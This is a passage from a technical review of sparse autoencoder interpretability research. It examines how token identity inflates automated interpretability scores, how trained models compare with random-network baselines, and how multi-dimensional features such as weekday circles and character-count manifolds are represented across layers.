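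The exact percentages depend on cutoffs that Liu and Deng chose by inspecting the latents, but the pattern across layers changed little when they varied the cutoffs. The spelling requirement matters more because it favors groups such as "http", "HTTP" and "https", and a latent that promotes Malibu and Puglia would probably fail it. So the low share in the middle layers means that few latents there correspond to a single word and its variants, though the others may still have a clear meaning.

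Some of these latents may lack both a clear trigger and a clear effect on the next token because they mainly direct attention. Liu and Deng found that interactions between latents and the next layer's attention heads were strongest in the middle layers. In the median case, ablating latents that seemed to control what a position attends to changed the targeted attention at least 43 times as much as ablating comparable latents did. For latents that seemed to attract attention from later positions, the factor was at least 9. An explanation could say that a latent makes a position attend to a particular kind of earlier token, but automated tests that check only which text activates the latent, or only which tokens it promotes, would give that explanation a low score.

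The evidence therefore doesn't show that latents become inherently harder to explain with depth. Results differ between neurons and latents, and between tests of triggers, effects and broad meaning. The standard automated score uses only triggers, which gives first-layer latents an advantage. In Gemma, that advantage largely disappeared once an agent put more work into the descriptions, so good scores at layer 0 are a poor predictor of how well the same low-effort method will work in deeper layers, even if a more careful method can explain the latents there.

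## How much of a high interpretability score is only token identity?

A latent that fires on one word is very easy for an automated judge to recognize. In fuzzing, a common test of a latent's explanation, the experimenter marks tokens in several passages. The judge, a language model, then uses the explanation to decide whether the marked tokens activate the latent. If the explanation is "the word 'papers'", the judge only has to check whether the marked word is "papers". It can get every passage right, for a perfect AUROC of 1.

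If a latent scores high only because it detects a particular token, its score is no evidence that the model has computed anything. The embedding already identifies the token before the first layer runs, so the latent only repeats information from the input.

An explanation can score highly even when it is wrong. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a latent at layer 0 of the 32-layer Pythia-6.9B that fires on "Kre" in names such as Kreikas and Kregen. Its explanation described words that start with "Re" and often indicate repetition or renewal. The explanation still scored 0.961, presumably because the shared letters were enough for the judge to pick out the right tokens.

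### Scores for networks that have learned nothing

To find out how much of the score depends on learning, Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on transformers with random weights. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each.

| Version | Token embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomized, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
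| Re-randomized throughout | Random, with the trained mean and variance | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | Pythia's values before training | Pythia's values before training |
| Control | New random noise each time a token appears | Learned |

In the three random networks, a word always starts from the same vector, but in the control it has a different vector every time it appears, so an SAE has no stable token identity to find.

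Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the residual stream has dimensions, with 32 active on each token. The researchers sampled 100 latents per SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and judged them.

Heap and colleagues tested every fourth layer of Pythia-6.9B, and the fuzzing results for the trained model and the random networks overlapped. The control stayed close to chance. In the 70-million-parameter model, the random networks did worse than the trained one, but the gap narrowed as the models grew. This difference in size may be why the score did separate trained from random networks in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer transformer. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results in the two models where Heap and colleagues tried it.

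In the three smallest models, scores fell with depth in much the same way in random networks as in trained ones. So a falling score doesn't by itself show that deeper layers have learned more complicated features. In the one-billion-parameter model, scores didn't decline overall.

Reconstruction quality didn't separate the versions well either. The random networks' explained variance was generally closer to the trained model's than to the control's. The share of loss recovered isn't informative here, because a random network predicts text very poorly with or without an SAE.

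An SAE can find nameable latents in an untrained network because the token embedding remains in the residual stream at every depth, along with whatever the random layers add. An SAE for Pythia-6.9B has 262,144 latents, about five for every token in the vocabulary, so it has ample room for something like the lookup dictionary that is possible at layer 0.

Heap and colleagues offer a more general argument. Suppose an activation is a sum of a few features plus noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is mostly zeros and the columns of $D$ are the feature directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

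$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

A random layer can change the directions of features while keeping the same few present, so it can pass on the sparse structure of language without having learned any of it. Random MLPs may also add to this structure, since word vectors became easier to reconstruct sparsely after passing through one. The paper leaves open which effect matters more.

The average fuzzing score of an SAE can't show that its latents reflect anything the model learned. In Pythia-6.9B, this holds for deep layers as well as early ones. But equal scores may have different causes. A latent in a trained model could score 0.9 because it represents something general that is easy to describe, while one in a random network gets the same score for detecting the token "papers".

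### Token distribution entropy

To tell these cases apart, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a latent's activity is spread over different tokens. They took the passages that activate the latent most strongly and added up its activation on each token. If $p_t$ is the share of the total that falls on token $t$, the token distribution entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of 0. If half of a latent's activation falls on "funeral", a quarter on "burial" and a quarter on "grave", then

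$$H = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) + \tfrac{1}{4}(2) = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

Activation spread evenly over eight tokens gives 3 bits. (The values that Heap and colleagues list for individual latents all lie between 0 and 1, so they seem to use a rescaled version.)

Average entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but it was generally lower in the random networks and did not rise with depth. The table gives the entropy and fuzzing score of two randomly chosen latents from each tested layer of the trained Pythia-6.9B.

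| Layer (of 32) | Latent A: entropy | Latent A: score | Latent B: entropy | Latent B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| 8 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| 12 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
| 24 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| 28 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Two latents per layer are far too few to establish a trend in the scores, but these latents differ in ways the averages don't show. Both latents at layer 0 are close to pure token detectors. At layers 16 and 20, some latents have activations spread over many tokens and still score 0.9 or more.

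The study's best evidence in favor of SAEs comes from latents that respond to many tokens. In the random networks, the more tokens a latent responded to, the worse its explanation tended to score. That relationship was weaker in the trained model, and Heap and colleagues found well-explained latents that responded to many tokens only in that model. They concluded that only training produces the more complex features, even though they don't show up in the average score.

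The explanations of these better latents still leave a lot out. According to its explanation, latent A at layer 16 fires on numbers used as identifiers or counters in formal documents, but the numbers in its examples all come from European street addresses, such as "Hallenbadweg 4". Latent A at layer 20 fires on parts of surnames, according to its explanation, but its examples are mostly about film actresses, such as Lena Dunham and Angelina Jolie. "Number" and "surname" are enough for scores of 0.96 and 0.90, because few tokens in ordinary text are either. The scores depend mostly on the type of token and very little on the context, which is the part the model had to compute.

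Entropy is also only a rough measure of how abstract a latent is. A latent that fires equally on three spellings of "keep" represents a single word, but its entropy is 1.58 bits, higher than that of the funeral latent. Conversely, a latent can have low entropy even though it depends on context. Latent A at layer 8 appears to fire on the breaks between paragraphs in fiction, so it must depend on the kind of text, but its entropy is low because it responds to nearly the same token every time. The neuron that Gurnee and colleagues found for "return" in Go code would have an entropy of almost zero for the same reason.

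### How many latents respond to a single token?

Estimates of how common single-token latents are differ by a factor of thousands, even for the same SAE. The low estimate comes from Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, who analyzed 3.9 million latents in six models. They took the 20 tokens that activate a latent most strongly and computed two numbers:

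$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1} \qquad\qquad \text{purity} = \frac{n}{20}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the two highest activations, and $n$ is the number of the 20 places that contain one word or its variants. A latent counts as single-token if its gap is at least 0.3, its purity is at least 0.6 and its top token is a complete word. If the two highest activations are 10 and 6, and forms of "triangle" fill 16 places, the gap is 0.4 and the purity is 0.8, so the latent counts as single-token.

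In the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, 364 latents passed, with 331 of them (91%) in layer 0 and only one in layer 8. Cho and colleagues report an overall prevalence of 1.48%, but they divide by the 24,576 latents in a single layer. Dividing by the latents in all 12 layers gives 0.12%.

The high estimate, from Dooms and Wilhelm's *Tokenized SAEs* (2024), is that 35–45% of the latents in the same SAEs mainly reconstruct common single tokens. Their hand labels for the first 21 latents at layer 8 fit this. Nine of those latents fired on one word or piece of a word, such as "told" or "recipe", and four more fired on a small group of words, such as "weeks", "months" and "years".

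The strict rule misses most of the latents that only identify tokens. These SAEs read the residual stream as it enters each layer, so at layer 0 their input is only the token embedding and the position, before the model has computed anything. Every latent there can depend only on the current token and its position, yet the rule accepts just 1.35% of them. One reason is that a latent that fires equally on "triangle" and "Triangle" has a gap of 0 and fails. Another is that the rule requires a complete word. Without that requirement, the number of accepted latents across all 12 layers rises from 364 to 4,227.

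So the 91% concentration in layer 0 describes a small and unusual group of latents, at a site that represents little besides token identity. The middle of the network could still contain many looser token detectors.

Cho and colleagues also checked whether latents persist from one layer to the next. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of the latents at layer 0 had no close match (a decoder column with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3) at layer 1. A dictionary for the token embedding is therefore a poor guide to what an SAE will find one block later. From layer 1 to layer 2, only 16.0% had no match. The change took longer in Gemma 2 2B, where 82.8% of latents had no match from layer 0 to layer 1, 51.9% from layer 1 to layer 2, and fewer than 5% in later steps.

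Single-token latents in the Gemma models also aren't concentrated in layer 0. Cho and colleagues describe them as spread over layers 0–4. However, their layer-by-layer counts for Gemma come from a different detector, which identifies decoder columns that point towards one token's embedding. It accepts only the top 1% of latents in each layer, so it can count at most about 164 of 16,384. It found 157 at layer 2 and 129 at layer 12. Because of this cap, the counts can't show whether single-token latents are much more common in early layers.

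### What happens when a single-token latent is removed

A latent that only repeats the input might still affect the model's output. Cho and colleagues tested this by subtracting one latent's contribution from the residual stream wherever the latent was active. They measured the change in the model's score for the latent's own token as the next token. In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and SAE, this score fell significantly more than it did for comparable latents.

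The kind of damage caused by removing a latent seemed to depend on its depth. In the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, removing a latent in the last quarter of the layers lowered the token's score by 0.262 on average, compared with 0.020 in the first quarter. Removing early latents caused about seven times as much total disruption in later layers as removing late ones. Cho and colleagues concluded that early latents act through the layers that follow, while late ones act directly on the output.

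The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. In a 26-layer model, a layer in the first quarter has about 22 layers after it, and one in the last quarter has about three. If removing a latent disrupted each later layer equally, removing an early one would cause about seven times as much total disruption as removing a late one. The ratio in the other three comparisons ranged from 4 to 16, so early latents may have some extra influence with certain SAEs, but position alone could explain much of the difference.

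The effect on the output does not always grow with depth, either. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing a latent lowered the token's score by 1.83 at layer 1, 0.99 at layer 16 and 0.28 at layer 29. The results also depend on how researchers trained the SAE. In Gemma 3 1B, the effect was significant in 9 of 26 layers with the Gemma Scope SAEs but in 18 of 25 with another group's SAEs.

Many of the effects are also tiny. With Gemma Scope on Gemma 2 2B, the median change was 0.0024, which lowers the odds of the token by about a quarter of one percent. That token is the one the model has just read, which is seldom the next one. The experiment makes it hard to dismiss single-token latents as pure artifacts, but provides little evidence that they take part in complex computation.

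### Giving the SAE a lookup table

Dooms and Wilhelm blame the training data for the large number of token latents. Some short sequences of tokens are more than a million times as common as others, so an SAE can reduce its average error most easily by memorizing the common ones. In the SAEs they tested, common tokens had lower reconstruction error and activated fewer latents.

Their remedy was to take this job away from the latents. Dooms and Wilhelm added a table with one vector $T_t$ for each token $t$ in the vocabulary:

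$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{pre}} + T_t$$

Before training, $T_t$ is set to the activation that the token produces at that layer when it is the only text after the opening marker, so the latents have to account only for what context adds.

At layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an SAE with a table reached the same reconstruction quality as one without it, using about 25% fewer active latents. The table helped at every layer Dooms and Wilhelm tested in that model, from 5 to 11. In the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B, they measured the percentage increase in the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations.

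| Layer (of 24) | Without table | With table | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7.6% | 4.5% | 41% |
| 16 | 8.1% | 5.5% | 32% |
| 20 | 15.5% | 12.1% | 22% |

Token identity therefore still accounts for much of what an SAE must reconstruct in deep layers, though the table removes a smaller share of the damage as depth increases. These SAEs were only lightly trained, so the exact percentages may change with more training.

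The table also lets us test whether the latents are still interpretable once they no longer have to encode the token. In a blind study at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, Dooms and Wilhelm rated 20 latents from each SAE on two five-point scales. Adding the table to a TopK SAE raised average complexity from 1.7 to 3.0, where 1 means a single token and 5 means deep meaning. Consistency, or how reliably a latent followed one pattern, rose from 3.4 to 4.2. The sample is very small, but if token identity were all that made these latents interpretable, consistency should have fallen.

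### Random dictionaries in the middle layers

Heap and colleagues randomized the language model, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) kept the trained model and randomized parts of the SAE. One baseline, the frozen encoder, keeps the weights that determine when each latent fires at their random starting values, apart from a threshold. Another, the soft-frozen decoder, keeps each latent's decoder column at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

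All their language-model experiments used middle layers. The table shows the results for one type of SAE, with an L0 of 160. Probing accuracy is how well the single best latent identifies a property such as a news story's topic, and guessing gives 0.50. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject such as Paris without altering other facts about it.

| Model and layer | Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
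|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 of 26 | Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| | Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| | Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 19 of 26 | Explained variance | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| | Probing accuracy | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| | Causal editing | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3 8B, layer 16 of 32 | Explained variance | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
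| | Probing accuracy | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| | Causal editing | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

The probing results suggest that scores are substantially inflated. The frozen encoder achieved 62–80% of the trained SAE's lead over guessing, although its latents fire on random combinations of the model's activations. Korznikov and colleagues think this is largely because some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a given concept by chance.

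They measured automated interpretability only at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. There, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88, on a test where guessing gives 0.50. The soft-frozen decoder is a weak baseline, though, because the score depends on when a latent fires, which the encoder determines, and the encoder was still trained. The decoder could also learn to some extent, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 fixes only 64% of a column's squared length and the rest can point in any learned direction. The frozen encoder is the fairer test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7, so learning when to fire matters a great deal to the score.

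The causal editing results at the two deeper sites are even less informative. An edit that changes nothing fails to alter the target fact but leaves all the others intact, so it should score about 0.5. One SAE at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the corresponding trained SAE. By that depth, attention may already have copied the facts about Paris to later positions, where the edit can't reach them. Trained and random SAEs get similar scores there because the test barely works, so the similarity isn't evidence about the quality of their latents.

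Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The recovered features were almost all the most common ones. This agrees with Dooms and Wilhelm's account of why SAEs favor common tokens, and it suggests that a good reconstruction score doesn't mean the SAE has found rare features too.

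### Where the inflation is greatest

High interpretability scores are easiest to get at layer 0. Heap and colleagues compared SAEs for Pythia-1B trained on one billion tokens with SAEs trained on one million. The SAEs trained on less data reconstructed activations much worse, but their interpretability scores were only slightly lower in the earliest layers and dropped sharply in deeper ones. An SAE needs very little training to find tokens in layers near the input, so a good score there is weak evidence that the method works well.

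The problem can also occur in deeper layers, even when researchers look for abstract features. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took the top 100 candidate "reasoning" latents for each combination of model, layer and dataset, and inserted the tokens that most activate them into text that involves no reasoning. This alone significantly raised the activation of 45–90% of the latents, depending on the combination. Some of these responses were weak, and a latent that reacts to the word "therefore" can also track an argument. Still, a label such as "reasoning" needs this kind of check before anyone relies on it.

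At layer 0, it is reasonable to discount almost all of the fuzzing score as evidence that the model has computed something. No single discount fits the middle layers. Random networks can match the average score there too, but some latents in trained models respond consistently to many tokens, and Dooms and Wilhelm's latents stayed interpretable when a lookup table accounted for the tokens. Much of the inflation in those layers comes from easy tests, on which a vague explanation or a lucky match can score well. It would therefore affect any claims that rest on average scores, whether they are about the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet or a one-layer model.

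## What do middle layers represent that a list of separate features can miss?

If a layer mostly represents token identity, a list of active SAE latents can describe it almost completely. The list could miss more in the middle layers, where features may combine in structured ways, need several dimensions each, or span several layers or many tokens. Experiments give each possibility some support. However, some of the best examples come from early layers, which counts against the idea that early layers are always easy to interpret and deep ones hard.

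### Combinations

Attributes of a passage can combine in many ways, just as tokens can. Suppose a layer tracks the topic (20 options), language (5), tone (4) and whether the current statement is negated (2). An SAE needs 20 + 5 + 4 + 2 = 31 latents if the layer adds a separate vector for each option, but up to 20 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 800 if the layer has a separate representation for each combination.

Relations are harder to list than attributes. With 100 people and ten attitudes that one person can have towards another, a dictionary could describe any single relation using 210 latents: 100 for the person with the attitude, ten for the attitude and 100 for its target. Giving each relation its own latent would take 100 × 10 × 99 = 99,000. But suppose one activation has to represent that Anna trusts Boris and Clara distrusts David. The same six latents would be active if Anna distrusted David and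 Clara trusted Boris, or if Anna trusted David and Clara distrusted Boris, so the list of active latents would be correct but wouldn't show who trusts whom. A transformer may avoid much of this ambiguity by keeping the two relations at different token positions, since each position has its own vector.

Some evidence suggests that larger combinations appear deeper in a model. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) trained linear probes on each of the 28 layers of Llama 3.2 3B. Properties of one object, such as whether it is edible, were easiest to read at layers 2–7. Relations between two things, such as whether an animal would eat a certain food, were easiest to read at layers 8–12. The validity of four-part analogies, such as "Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken", was easiest to read at layers 10–15.

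The order was less tidy in the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B. Relations and analogies both peaked at layers 12–16, became harder to read, and peaked again at layers 25–33. The first peak is well within the first 30% of the model. In the smaller model, adding about 100 words of filler after the text moved even the simple properties into deeper layers. So a deep layer may hold a simple fact about earlier text rather than something more abstract.

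These probes are also evidence against the worry that a list of separate features would miss such combinations. If a linear probe can detect whether an analogy is valid, there is a direction for that combination, and an SAE could have a latent for it. The difficulty is that a dictionary might need too many such directions.

### Do models use their deeper layers to combine more?

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) argue in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* that much of a model's depth isn't used for building ever larger combinations. They worked mainly with the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B and maths problems. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model at earlier tokens barely changed the computation at later tokens, except for a few layers at the very top. The second half still mattered for the current prediction. They concluded that these layers mostly refine the probabilities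 for the next token and don't produce intermediate results for later use.

They also checked whether models use deeper layers for harder problems. For each problem, they averaged the layer numbers, weighting each layer by how much skipping it affected later tokens. This average didn't rise with the difficulty of maths problems or with the number of steps in a chain of factual questions. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the much shallower Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computation over more layers.

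If this is right, the last layers of a large model may hold fewer unfamiliar kinds of feature than their depth suggests. The result is less reassuring for the layers up to the midpoint, where Csordás and colleagues found that layers depend on one another. They also measured the error of their linear maps over the whole activation, so they could have missed a new computation that accounts for little of the variance. Their samples were small, with 20 problems per difficulty level. Models they trained from scratch on maths did use deeper layers for later steps, so transformers can learn to do this.

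### Days of the week on a circle

A different problem arises if a single feature needs more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define when this is so. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into two parts, $a$ and $b$, that meet one of two conditions. Either the parts are statistically independent,

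$$p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$$

or they are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts, and breeds of dog an example of parts that never occur together. A feature that no rotation can split in either way is irreducible.

Points spread around a circle are irreducible. Since their coordinates satisfy $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, knowing $a$ leaves at most two possible values for $b$, however the circle is rotated.

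To find such features, Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents whose decoder columns pointed in similar directions, then examined what each group could reconstruct by itself. At layer 7 of the 12-layer GPT-2 small, the days of the week lay in order around a circle in one group's reconstructions. The months and the years of the twentieth century did the same in other groups. Days and months also formed circles at layer 8 of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, though that layer is early by the 30% convention.

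The circles affect the model's answers. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday questions correctly and 125 of 144 month questions. At the day's token, the researchers changed the position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this moved the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. The effect faded around layers 15–17, where the model copies the day to the final token.

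*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" by first computing 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. This suggests that the model doesn't add months by moving around its circular representation of them. The sum appears at layer 18 of 32. When the researchers copied the relevant part of that layer's activation into an ordinary addition problem, the model answered 14 or, strangely, 114 in over 60% of cases, and never named a month. The circle of months was present at the word "August" throughout, but probes couldn't reliably find it at the final token until layers 22–25.

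The model still needs several dimensions to represent the sum. It also represents the sum on circles, but with periods suited to decimal numbers, such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 14 is at the same point as 4, so the model needs a circle with a longer period to distinguish them.

Feucht and colleagues also traced the addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP. The neurons form one cluster for each period. This is an unusually detailed account of a middle-layer computation. By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Fact Finding* couldn't explain how five early MLPs looked up an athlete's sport. The depth of a computation may matter less here than whether it follows a simple rule. The result also qualifies the claim that the second half of a model only refines its prediction, since the layers after 18 turn a number into a month.

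Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the space between the days means anything. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, they moved Llama 3.1 8B's activation around the weekday circle in equal steps at layer 2. The model's later activity hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, as one would expect from seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

Engels and colleagues suggested that the circle might also track time continuously, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" shifted Monday towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues also found such shifts, but clock times moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44–60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. Moving halfway to the next day along the circle changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally large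 move in another direction changed it by one to two hours.

For weekdays, then, a list of seven latents may lose little except which days are neighbours. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the result may not carry over to truly continuous quantities. They also note that low sensitivity is an imperfect sign that an activation is a normal state of the model.

### Counting the characters in a line

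*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line already contains, how wide the lines are, and whether the next word will fit.

The researchers averaged the activations after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions account for 95% of their variance. Moving an activation to a different count's position in this six-dimensional space was enough to change where the model broke the line.

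Arranging the counts along a curve keeps neighbouring counts distinct while using only a few dimensions. Giving every count its own perpendicular direction would take 150 dimensions. Placing the counts along a straight line would either put them too close together to tell apart or require enormous differences in vector length.

The curve also makes comparison easier. As a simplification, place a count $i$ on a circle at the angle $it$ and a line width $k$ at the angle $kt$, for some small angle $t$. An attention head can rotate one of them by a fixed angle $\varphi$ before comparing them, which gives the score

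$$\cos\big((k - i)\,t - \varphi\big)$$

The score is highest when $k - i = \varphi/t$, so the head responds when a particular number of characters remain, whatever the line width. If $k$ and $i$ were each represented by a single number, the head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing without marking the end of the line. Gurnee and colleagues found several heads that rotate the real curve by different amounts. Together, these heads could distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, which one head alone couldn't do.

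Ten latents from a sparse dictionary together reproduced this curve well. They covered the counts in overlapping ranges, such as 35–55 and 45–65, and usually two or three were active at once. But someone who looked at them one at a time would see ten vague detectors with many interactions between them, and it is simpler to describe one quantity on a curve. Gurnee and colleagues call this extra burden a "complexity tax". They also credit the latents with leading them to the curve, since their first attempt, using only probes and patching, had mostly failed.

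This example counts against blaming depth because, at least for this task, the early representation is more intricate than the late one. The model begins counting in layers 0 and 1, and the curve is already present at layer 2. About 90% of the way through the model, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular spaces and form flatter curves. A flat boundary there separates most cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't, with an AUROC of 0.91.

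### How SAEs break up a curve

Character counting might be a special case, so in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked at a range of concepts, including colours, temperatures and years. ("Manifold" here means a curve or curved surface in activation space.) They trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

An ideal SAE would represent each curve with a small, fixed group of latents, with no more latents than the curve has dimensions. It could also divide the curve into sections and give each its own latent. The real SAEs fell between these two cases, a pattern the researchers call dilution. They used many overlapping, partly redundant latents, and needed far more of them to reconstruct a curve than the curve has dimensions. For calendar years, some latents responded to the decade, while others responded to the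 final digit and so fired once every ten years.

Dilution may explain why two SAEs trained on the same layer often learn different latents, since there is no single correct way to divide a curve into sections. It may also explain why changing one latent often has odd effects, because the change can push an activation off the curve.

Bhalla and colleagues could partly undo this dilution by grouping latents whose activity was related. A statistical model of which latents tend to fire together or separately recovered groups for temperature, colour, political bias and, unexpectedly, uncertainty in scientific measurements. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder columns, the method Engels and colleagues used to find the weekday circle, worked poorly. The researchers call regrouping latents unreliable because some latents respond to several concepts. They tested only one layer, so their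 results don't show that dilution gets worse with depth.

T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the line-length study on openly available models. SAE latents recovered position within the line, but standard automated explanations of those latents often missed their role in counting.

### Intrinsic dimension

A more general measure of a layer's complexity could be its intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to specify a point within a set of activations. The character-count curve bends through six dimensions, but its intrinsic dimension is 1 because the count alone specifies a point on it.

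Researchers can estimate this from distances between points. In a set with intrinsic dimension $d$, the number of neighbours within a small distance $r$ grows in proportion to $r^d$, so doubling the distance doubles the number of neighbours on a curve and quadruples it on a sheet. A common estimate needs only each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$:

$$d \approx \frac{1}{\text{average of } \ln (r_2 / r_1)}$$

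If the average is 0.05, the estimate is 20.

*The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models* (2023) found that, in models of proteins and images, intrinsic dimension rose over the first layers and then fell. *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (2024) reported a similar peak in several language models, somewhat before the middle of the network. The layers at the peak were the first whose activations transferred well to other language tasks. The rise and fall in dimension fits the report by McDougall and colleagues that the number of active latents rises through the network and drops near the end.

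Csordás and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Skean and others that found an information bottleneck in the middle of such models. This seems to conflict with the result on intrinsic dimension, but the two may be compatible because intrinsic dimension and the amount of information are different quantities.

An SAE can succeed even when the intrinsic dimension is high. If 40 separate features vary independently, the intrinsic dimension is 40, and an SAE can list them perfectly with 40 active latents. The character-count curve is harder for an SAE to describe simply, although its intrinsic dimension is only 1. A peak in intrinsic dimension in the middle layers is a reason to allow more active latents there, but it is weak evidence that a list of features misses something.

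### Features spread over several layers

Most SAEs read one layer at a time, so they could miss features that several layers represent jointly, which is called cross-layer superposition. Suppose the MLP in layer 10 writes the same vector $v$ for "lawyer" and "judge", and the MLP in layer 11 adds $w$ for "lawyer" but $-w$ for "judge". An SAE on layer 10's MLP output can't distinguish the two professions. An SAE on the residual stream after layer 11 can, because the stream then contains either $v + w$ or $v - w$, but it still can't capture what later layers add.

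Anthropic proposed crosscoders in 2024 as a response. A crosscoder is like an SAE, but it uses one list of latents $z$ to reconstruct several layers at once:

$$\hat{x}^{(l)} = W_{\text{dec}}^{(l)}\, z + b^{(l)} \quad \text{for each layer } l$$

The ten character-count latents came from a crosscoder with 10 million latents. The crosscoder was "weakly causal", meaning that each latent reads from one layer and helps reconstruct that layer and later ones. Each latent has a separate decoder column for each layer, so it can represent a feature whose direction changes with depth.

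The counting task also shows why such a tool is useful in the first layers. Five attention heads in layer 0 each write almost along a single line, and only their sum forms a curve. Heads in layer 1 then sharpen that curve. The layer 0 heads predict the count with an $R^2$ (the share of variance they explain) of 0.93, and 11 heads across both layers reach 0.97.

However, joining the activations of all layers into one long vector produces a single list of latents for the whole model, which can't show at which layers a latent switches on or off. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) first tried this in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, but gave it up for that reason. They instead trained one SAE on activations from every layer, treating each layer's activation as a separate example. The same latents are then available at every layer, so each one can be followed through the model.

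They expected a latent to switch on at some layer and stay on, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers have written. Over 10 million tokens, most latents were active at several layers, but on any single token, a latent was usually active at only one.

Both can be true if, for example, a latent fires at layer 4 on one token and at layer 8 on another. The variance of its layer number is then 4 over both tokens but 0 on each token alone. In the real SAEs, the variance on a single token was only about 1–10% of a latent's variance over all tokens. The same representation may therefore appear at different depths for different tokens, which would fit Busigin and Pinter's finding that words split into more pieces take more layers to assemble.

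The method may partly explain why these latents are active in so few layers. The SAEs kept only 32 latents per layer, so a latent could be dropped while its direction was still present in the activations. The SAEs also reconstructed the activations poorly in some models. In Gemma 2 2B, replacing the activations with their reconstruction raised the loss by 1.48, which cuts the geometric mean probability of the correct token to less than a quarter of its original value. To check whether the layers held the same information in different formats, Lawson and colleagues translated each layer's activations into a format closer to the final layer's, but the overall pattern remained.

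Directions seem to persist across more layers than the activity of individual latents does. After the first few layers of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the latents that Cho and colleagues studied had a match in the next layer, although their threshold for similarity was loose. The weekday circle also carries over between layers. Engels and colleagues used the plane their SAE had found at layer 8 of Mistral 7B to change the day at layer 6, and the new answer's score was on average 2.32 higher than the original answer's. A circle fitted directly to the layer 8 activations had almost no effect at layer 6. An SAE from one middle layer can therefore provide information about nearby layers, even if the list of active latents changes quickly between them.

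### Meanings that extend over many tokens

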